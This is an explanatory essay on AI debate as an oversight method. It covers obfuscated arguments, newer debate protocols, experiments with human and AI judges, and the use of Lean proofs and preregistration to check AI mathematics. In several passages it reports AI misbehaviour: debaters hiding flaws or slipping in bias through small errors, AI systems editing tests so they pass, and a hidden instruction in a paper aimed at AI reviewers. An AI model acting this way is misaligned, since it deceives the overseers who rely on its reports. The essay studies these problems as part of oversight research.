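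Debaters with unlimited computing power could find every flaw in an argument, but real AI systems can't. According to Barnes and Christiano, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify, which is much less than the 2018 proposal hoped for. Debate might still help people check arguments too long for them to read, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computing used to train the debaters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes obfuscation as a major obstacle for the early protocols, though newer ones avoid it for some kinds of argument.

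Barnes and Christiano also believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough, though they did not try to count such decisions. They reasoned that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts make the reasoning short, but the expert's trust in those concepts may come from experience that is hard to put into an argument.

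An AI system may have the same difficulty with what it learned from data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater would remember how the rule had done on each example, so finding a false figure would be as hard as finding a factor of RSA-2048.

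## Debate rules that refuse arguments too delicate to check

Barnes and Christiano found no way to assign the burden of proof that would defeat obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can find, without also defeating long honest ones. Computer scientists have since proposed three protocols that divide the burden differently. All three are meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but under each, an honest debater with a true claim can still lose. In what follows, Alice defends a claim and Bob challenges it.

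### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't defend a false claim by inventing new sub-claims as she goes, because she has already written out the whole argument and Bob can check every step.

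The name refers to limits on the work of both the debaters and the judge. For an argument of *T* steps, the debaters' computing grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is not much more than it takes to write the argument. The number of human judgements does not grow. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper's example is a contract drafted by an AI system, where a single misplaced comma could cost millions. A person would have to read only a few sentences of it, however long it was.

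A constant number of judgements is enough if people always give the same verdict on the same step. In practice their verdicts vary, so the researchers also designed a version that allows for this. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is clearly flawed, say 75%. If Bob challenges her estimate, raters vote, and she wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

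Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem uses a number *K* for how fast they can add up. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by less than *K* points. The number of ratings grows with *K*², and *K* can be as large as the number of steps. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the protocol saves the judge work only if *K* is well below 100, so it already favours arguments that can survive small errors.

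The protocol's main limit is that a person must be able to check Alice's whole written argument, given enough time. An AI system can't use the protocol for an answer it reached without such an argument. Writing everything down also gives up an advantage of the 2018 proposal, in which debaters had to expand only the disputed part of an argument.

### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate brings back the step-by-step narrowing but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to choose which sub-claim is false. Each round goes as follows:

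1. Alice breaks the current claim into a few sub-claims.
2. Bob states how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and it becomes the next claim.
4. Alice predicts whether Bob's estimate for that claim was too high or too low.

Bob must then estimate the probabilities of the new claim's sub-claims. If those estimates imply a different probability for the claim than he gave before, Alice earns the difference, provided she predicted its direction. In the last round, a human judge's ruling replaces Bob's estimates.

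Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she makes the same kind of argument in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw, because Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

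Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to someone reviewing a large piece of code. He may be unable to find the bug, but he can tell from the structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice supplies enough tests, together the tests can be convincing even if Bob doubts each one.

An honest Alice who knows the answers can punish Bob for lying. If he gives a true sub-claim a 40% chance, she picks it and predicts that his estimate is too low. Either he corrects himself in a later round and is penalized for the inconsistency, or he keeps lying until the human judge rules against him. The stakes rise each round so that this final correction outweighs anything Alice lost earlier. The stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1 when there are three levels of sub-claims and the stability number, described below, is 4.

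But Bob can also cast a little doubt on every sub-claim. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with ten sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob gives each a 90% chance and adds that exactly one is false. On his account her conclusion is certainly wrong, yet each estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. He gave the same estimates for the obfuscated argument, and Alice earns little from correcting them even though she is right.

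The protocol therefore guarantees a win only for stable arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* if changing the probability of each sub-claim by at most *ε* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρ* × *ε*, so a low *ρ* means a stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to hold has a *ρ* of 10.

The main theorem covers debates with *d* levels of sub-claims. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answers earns at least 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. A dishonest Alice earns at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Training Alice to earn as much as possible should therefore push her towards correct answers. Bob is safe from obfuscated arguments even when Alice's argument is unstable.

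Using these guarantees would take a lot of computation. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, and Bob's error has to be smaller than that for the training signal to be useful. The bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the error and with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. For ten sub-claims, the second factor is about a billion. The theorem also covers Alice's average record over many questions and does not guarantee the right result on each one.

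The theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, the chance that one sub-claim is true given the others. The corrected definition uses the chance of each sub-claim taken alone, as above. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. For doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, the researchers had checked a version of their theorem about varying judgements with Lean, a mechanical proof checker.

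### Letting the opponent object that an argument is too sensitive

Chen, Li and Xun then published a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims, but now she must also say which of them are true. All parties have agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the answers into a conclusion. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors in a few sub-claims, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, in a way described below, and the debate continues on that.

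Suppose an AI system has written a research paper, and Alice claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone accepts that it is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is not justified, no more than half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that Alice has misreported. Bob picks one paper at random from the two thirds that she listed as supporting her. His chance of catching a lie is at least

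(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

One random check has a one in four chance of catching a lie in this argument, so the argument's sensitivity is 4, the inverse of that chance. Eight random checks would catch a lie about 90% of the time, whether the literature contains a hundred papers or ten thousand.

Suppose Alice says that exactly 50 out of 99 papers support her. If even one of the 50 does not, she has no majority. Checking one of them at random would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the false one, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The sensitivity is 50. If the agreed limit is 4, Bob objects and Alice loses, whether or not her claim is true.

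For other ways of combining sub-claims, the researchers define sensitivity with a measure from the theory of computing called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, it takes 17 reversals to destroy the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 support it, one reversal is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If all of an argument's sub-claims must hold, its sensitivity equals the number of sub-claims.

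Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability equal to its weight divided by the total. The agreed rule gives the right conclusion from the right answers, so if Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers must form one of the sets that would overturn it. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most *ρ*, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which sub-claims are true, so obfuscation gives Alice no advantage over him.

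The chances multiply when a debate has several levels. If the debate has a depth of 3 and each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, Alice could have 99³ sub-claims at the bottom, almost a million.

| Support that Alice reports at each level | Sensitivity | Sub-claims at the bottom | Debates needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of 99, where a majority is enough | 4 | 970,299 | 4³ = 64 |
| 50 of 99, where a majority is enough | 50 | 970,299 | 50³ = 125,000 |
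| All 99, where all must hold | 99 | 970,299 | 99³ = 970,299 |

Each debate ends with a single human judgement. In the top row, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 147 repeats would catch it 90% of the time. In the bottom row, random debates are no better than checking everything.

Debate also saves no work when an argument is obfuscated. In Barnes and Christiano's logic example, each claim rested on two others that both had to be true, so the sensitivity was only 2. But there were ten rounds, so Bob would need on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, one for every claim at the bottom. Halving the set of possible factors of RSA-2048 a thousand times would require about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ debates. The judge therefore has to limit the number of rounds as well as the sensitivity.

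### What the October 2026 protocol guarantees

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves three results, where *ρ* is the limit on sensitivity and *d* is the depth:

- **Completeness.** If Alice's answer is right, she always wins, whatever Bob does. This requires that she can build an argument with a sensitivity of at most *ρ* at every step, and that she knows the answer to every sub-claim.
- **Soundness.** If Alice's answer is wrong, then P(Alice loses) ≥ 1 ÷ *ρ*^*d*, whatever she does. Repeating the debate on the order of *ρ*^*d* × log *n* times, where *n* is the length of the question, leaves her almost no chance of escaping.
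- **Lower bound.** If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a judge who wants to be right with probability 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*^*d* human judgements, under any protocol of this kind.

With a sensitivity of 4, a depth of 3 and a 10% chance of error, the lower bound is 0.8 × 64, which rounds up to 52 judgements. The 147 repeats above are less than three times that. The proof shows that a judge who asks too few questions will almost certainly miss some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion, and so would treat a true claim and a false one alike.

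The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, which people can question but not look inside, and that all the questions at the bottom are different. Other areas of computer science have much stronger protocols for checking a computation when the checker can read its code. The researchers think an equivalent for human judgement is implausible, though they leave open whether some looser assumption would help.

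The theorem guarantees the right answer only if the judge is right about the last question and the agreed rule for combining sub-claims is right. The second condition is easy to underestimate. If most papers on a subject are honest and competent but share a mistaken method, Alice can win with a false claim, because every check on a paper will support her.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantees hold for every question, not just on average, and because Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. In the earlier protocol, his winning strategy could depend on hers in complicated ways, which would probably make training less stable.

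### The true claims that lose

| Protocol | What Alice has to do | What Bob can do | True claims that lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Write out the whole argument | Point to a false step | Those with no argument that a person could check in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | Show where Bob's probabilities are wrong | Doubt many sub-claims a little | Those for which Alice has only unstable arguments |
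| October 2026 protocol | Answer every sub-claim and stay under the sensitivity limit | Object to the sensitivity, or check a sub-claim at random | Those for which Alice has only sensitive arguments |

Stability and sensitivity are the same property, so the last two protocols exclude the same arguments. Alice can win even if some of her arguments are delicate, because she needs only one stable argument. In the 50-of-99 case, she might drop the count of papers and cite several large trials that agree. But if every argument she knows is delicate, she loses even if her claim is true and both debaters know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this result because their protocol can't distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones. They describe the choice as erring on the side of safety.

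Defenders of such rules say that people should distrust any argument that depends precisely on many imprecise judgements. This is persuasive when the question is whether most of 99 papers support a claim and only 50 do. Suppose people misjudge each paper 5% of the time, independently. Their judgements will then show a majority in fewer than 60% of cases, whereas if 66 papers support the claim, they will almost always show a majority. A judge who refuses to rule on the close case loses very little, because the verdict would have been only slightly better than a coin toss.

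The defence is weaker when people can judge each step almost perfectly. One false step ruins a mathematical proof, but mathematicians rightly trust many long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions divide into those that need exact reasoning and those that rest on plenty of noisy evidence. The rules could then require debaters to prove the exact parts in a form that a program such as Lean can check, and to debate the rest. Nobody knows how many questions would divide this way.

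Critics on an online forum for AI safety researchers admired the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but doubted that it should make anyone much less worried about obfuscated arguments. They thought the problem had always been to distinguish honest arguments that look obfuscated from dishonest ones that really are, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. They did not think the new protocol solved the examples that had first raised the problem. The same objection applies to the October protocol, which excludes the same arguments.

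The critics were hopeful because debaters may usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know, and because the people in OpenAI's physics debates might have found better arguments by looking for more independent lines of evidence. But a model that has learned to translate a language without any paired texts may have no such argument for a correct translation. Advice about which experiment to run next is also difficult, because it depends on taste and it is unclear what independent evidence for it would look like.

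The other hope is a protocol that tests whether the debaters would know where to find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often see quickly that a step in a proof is wrong, so a long proof is sensitive but hard to obfuscate. The factor search is also sensitive, but nobody knows where to look for a flaw in it. A protocol that could tell these cases apart would let honest debaters win many more arguments.

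The critics are right that the new protocols do not rescue the honest arguments that obfuscated ones imitate. But the protocols provide two things a judge would lack by simply ignoring suspicious arguments: an exact test for which ones to ignore, and the result that a stable argument with a million sub-claims needs only about a hundred checks. How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

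### Experiments with human judges

The theorems assume a judge who answers the final question correctly. Two recent experiments used simpler formats than these protocols to test whether debate helps judges who make mistakes.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 192 people online. Each participant answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answers, then discussed the questions with an OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right. Before the discussion, half of them read two arguments from a model, one for each option, which amounts to a debate in which each side speaks once.

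The model answered three out of four questions correctly. The participants did worse, with 71% correct after talking to it. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no significant benefit from the arguments. A judge who accepted every answer the model gave would have beaten both groups.

The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, as participants who had read both sides were more accurate in those cases (*p* < 0.001). They also shifted less towards the model's answer overall. Cases where the model is wrong matter most for oversight, but the accuracy comparison was exploratory and needs a separate test. These participants also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers, probably because confidently trusting a model that is usually right gives better probabilities on average.

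In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the correct answer this time. Catching contradictions would work less well against a model that lied consistently. The participants also spent a median of only seven minutes on each question, so the study gives little evidence of how trained judges would do.

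A second study by Recchia and colleagues tested a way to help the judge without a debate. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an AI system's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The half who also got the system's suggestions about what to check scored 73%, against 74% for the others. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

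### Experiments with AI judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model, the proposer, answer a question and argue for its answer. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they also tested a format called consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers a computer can check.

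Earlier experiments had mostly found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from evidence the judge could not see, such as the passage a question was about. Elasky and colleagues instead showed the judge the whole problem and the whole answer. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

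| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate (percentage points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | < 0.01 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | < 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 0.93 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs and had no effect on the other two. The gain also depended on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure.

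In the three successful pairs, the judges' approval rate for wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Approving a wrong answer is the more serious error if the verdicts are used to train the proposer, because it rewards the wrong answer. On the programming problems, two independent proposers did not produce the same gain as a proposer and a critic, so extra computing alone does not explain the result.

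In the successful pairs, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in these pairs worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed full debates that ended in a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of such cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it tended to summarise the two sides instead of checking them. The two unsuccessful pairs met neither condition, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

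Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement did as well as those who saw the full debate, and in the successful pairs the two groups reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This is encouraging for protocols like doubly-efficient debate, in which one criticism of a complete answer is enough. It doesn't support protocols that narrow a dispute over many rounds, though the questions may have been too short for more rounds to help.

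The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues say the concern doesn't directly apply to their format, and they did not train any models on the judges' verdicts. A model trained to win debates might learn to write arguments that are hard to check, but the proposers here were only trying to solve the problem and defend their answers.

The forum critics complained that experiments since the original physics debates had been too limited to run into obfuscation. They would prefer well-trained judges who work on each question in depth, and would ask whether those judges are right nearly every time rather than whether debate significantly beats a baseline. The physics team had aimed for more than 90% accuracy, while the people who read both sides' arguments in the 2025 study reached 73%.

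## Which scientific norms carry over to AI debate

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often the judge was wrong. Someone who uses debate to supervise an advanced AI system will often have no answer to compare the verdict with. Scientists have the same problem with new results, and their norms help them cope with it. Each norm has a rough counterpart in a debate.

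| Norm in science | Nearest counterpart in a debate | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Questioning a saved copy of the debater, or asking a different model | Contradictions, and mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that the copies or models share |
| Data and code rules | Handing over something a machine can rerun, such as a formal proof | Gaps in the logic | A formal statement that differs from the real claim |
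| Registered reports | Fixing the sub-claims and the test before the check | An argument that shifts to suit the dispute | Choices the debater made privately before committing |

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano describe a rule under which the system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the dispute moved on to.

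The physics team introduced this rule to stop debaters from changing the meaning of a term such as "the iceberg" between rounds. The saved copy has no information about which definition will help the debater. If its definition matches the one the debater uses later, the opponent can attack the step that fails under that definition. Otherwise, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge.

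Nobody can save a copy of a person partway through a debate, so the physics team tried two substitutes. The first let debaters who got an unexpected answer go back to where the disputed term first appeared and change their later choices, though without some good faith this could have gone on indefinitely. The second brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

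Still, a saved copy is more like one of Boyle's extra witnesses than a second laboratory. It has the same training and beliefs as the debater, so questioning it doesn't expose honest mistakes or other flaws the debater doesn't know about. Cross-examination therefore doesn't stop obfuscated arguments. In theory, it lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle any question that has an argument a person could follow step by step, even if the argument is far too long to read, but real systems don't have that much power.

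A debater can also pass cross-examination and still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater, Alice, has to estimate probabilities. Suppose she is estimating how many raters would call each of 200 drug studies sound, and the judge tolerates errors of two percentage points. She could raise every estimate for one company's studies by one point. No single estimate would lose her the debate, but together they would make the company look better, even though the judge never asked about the company. Holland and colleagues calculate that the amount of information a debater can slip in this way grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds. Their result comes from a mathematical model and measures what the transcript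 contains, so it does not show how far a human judge would be swayed.

### Asking a different model

A different model is closer to a second laboratory, provided it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were like their own. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact figures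 may have changed.

Shared errors make agreement less informative. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and they agree on an answer. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the shared answer is right about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that the second model is also wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. The shared answer is then right only about 91% of the time, so the error rate among seemingly confirmed answers is more than four times as high.

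In a debate, the effect could be worse because the debaters can be copies of the same model. If Bob shares Alice's false belief, he has no reason to challenge it, and the judge never learns that there was anything to dispute.

Using a different model as the critic helps only if that model knows something the first does not. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model questioned another about difficult exam questions. The answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

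Disagreement between models is hard to interpret too. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. When the mathematician Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT about them, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination", according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). ChatGPT's response gives experts a reason to check the proof, but it's weak evidence against the result until somebody finds an error.

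### Handing over something a machine can rerun

A debater can support a mathematical claim with a proof written in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the starting assumptions. The Lean proof is the equivalent of a data and code package, and the judge can run the checker on it without trusting the debater or understanding the proof.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. The company's October release had 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

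OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problem, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

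Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Some of those are also hard for people to check. A colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

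Machine checking worked much better for a far longer proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any person could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof.

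HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one person who repeated the checks ran the proof through two other programs, which accepted it in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes. Agreement between these programs is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The checkers also follow exact rules, whereas language models learn from overlapping data.

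### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what the debater claimed. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal version that specialists had examined. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that version.

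In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists mathematically. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Proving that the theory exists and has a further property called a mass gap is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Peter Woit, who runs a blog on mathematics and physics at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but anyone who knows the subject can check his objection by comparing the formal statement with the official description, without having to find a faulty step.

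The written argument can also differ from the proof that the machine checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 when x is 0, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it, which showed that the theorem was true, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

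Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives (rates of change), while the corresponding Lean estimate requires five. The paper's estimate is stronger, so the Lean code doesn't confirm it, and a mathematician who uses it relies on a result that no machine has checked. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

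Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so specialists can still check one particular statement. That check is a good subject for a debate. Alice would hand over the formal proof, and Bob could argue only about whether the statement means what she claimed. The judge would have to understand a few definitions instead of 17 million lines. But most questions people want to ask an AI system, such as whether a plan is safe, have no formal version.

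### Committing before the check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains why an AI system doing social science needs limits like those of a registered report. The system could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people, then write its paper about the most surprising one. Its instructions might not mention this practice, and a judge reading the finished paper could easily miss it. A supervisor could require the system to file its analysis plan before it opens the data and to log everything it runs.

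The October 2026 debate protocol already includes this kind of commitment, because Alice gives her answers before Bob chooses which one to check. If she could change them after seeing his choice, his random check would prove little. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a person questioning a single model by fixing in advance how much evidence will be enough.

But a debater can commit in advance while already knowing the outcome. The economist studying the training course cannot know next year's wages when she files her plan, but Alice may have already worked out her answer and privately tried fifty ways of breaking it into sub-claims, keeping the one that best hides its weak point. A judge can limit this by fixing the standard before anyone has an answer to defend, as Mathlib's contributors did for the Riemann hypothesis.

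The same problem affects which claims reach a judge. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it considered significant. This selection matters a great deal for proofs that nobody has checked, although a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. Suppose the model correctly solves 350 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,650. Then 73 of the 423 apparent solutions, or 17%, would be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had chosen some of the questions itself, which a list of problems filed in advance would have settled.

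### Where a debate differs from a laboratory

Replication brings in new data, which can show that everyone involved is wrong. The ICARUS detector could overturn OPERA's claim that neutrinos travel faster than light because it did not rely on OPERA's faulty cable. A judge in a debate has only the argument, which comes from what the debaters already know, and more rounds can't correct a mistake that both of them share. Some claims do lead to predictions that people can test. If an AI system recommends a drug, doctors can run a trial, and debate is then most useful for deciding which drugs to try. But people can't safely test a claim about what would happen if they followed a dangerous plan.

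Unlike the natural phenomena that experimenters study, a debater can also learn to pass the checks applied to it. Human authors already try to trick AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper, since retracted by its publisher, with a figure that hid an instruction telling any AI reviewer to be favourable. The instruction was in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. AI systems in training have learned to edit the tests of their code so that the tests always pass, and some then behaved dishonestly in unrelated tasks.

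A check on a trained debater has to work against the best attempt to beat it, not just on average. Zhang and colleagues count an AI checker's approval as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the other side does. The people who verified the Riemann proof took a similar precaution. They ran their checks on an inert export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

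The speed of AI systems makes these norms harder to apply. The average result in OpenAI's October release took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, one such system could produce 722 manuscripts in about three months. One mathematician who spent a month refereeing each would need 60 years to check them. Machine checking can keep up. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify. For claims that have no formal version, the gap between producing and checking them will probably widen.

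### Refusing credit to what nobody can rerun

Given these limits, a judge could refuse credit to any claim that nobody can check in the time available. Zhang and colleagues' protocol does this by default, rejecting a claim if the review reaches its limit without enough evidence. They prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, however clever the AI system is, provided the bounds on errors in each check are correct.

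The rule is safe in that sense, but it also rejects true claims. Suppose each check catches a false claim 25% of the time and wrongly fails a true one 5% of the time. Ten checks would catch about 94% of false claims but also reject about 40% of true ones, and more checks would reject even more true claims. If Barnes and Christiano are right that many important decisions have no argument a judge could verify, a strict rule would also discard many of the answers that make a capable system useful.

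Mathematicians have not been strict about withholding credit from unverified results. In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had removed technical difficulties from his own work. Nobody had yet verified it, and he wasn't sure anyone understood it. Kim gave the result provisional credit, which he can withdraw if the proof fails.

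The Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding a Millennium Prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can therefore use Alpöge's theorem now, while the institute waits for people to study the proof. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered the mathematics around it.

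How strict a judge should be depends on how the claim will be used. Refusing credit is the better default when the verdicts will train the AI system, since rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than leaving a true one unrewarded. It also suits decisions that people can't reverse and results that others will build on, since a single sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. Provisional credit is better when the claim will be properly tested next anyway. A chemist who asks for ten promising compounds to synthesise loses little if seven fail, and requiring a checkable argument for each might exclude the three that work.

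Warnings need a different rule. Barnes and Christiano want a model that recommends a plan to reveal the consequences it expects, including those people would dislike. Suppose one debater warns that a plan is dangerous but can't give an argument the judge can check. If the judge gives the warning no credit, the plan goes ahead, and a rule meant to be cautious leads to the riskier outcome. It would be safer to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. But a dishonest debater could then block any plan by inventing dangers, so the judge would have to consider the harm from delay. A warning that nobody can check might justify a month of further tests before releasing a new drug, but not a permanent ban.
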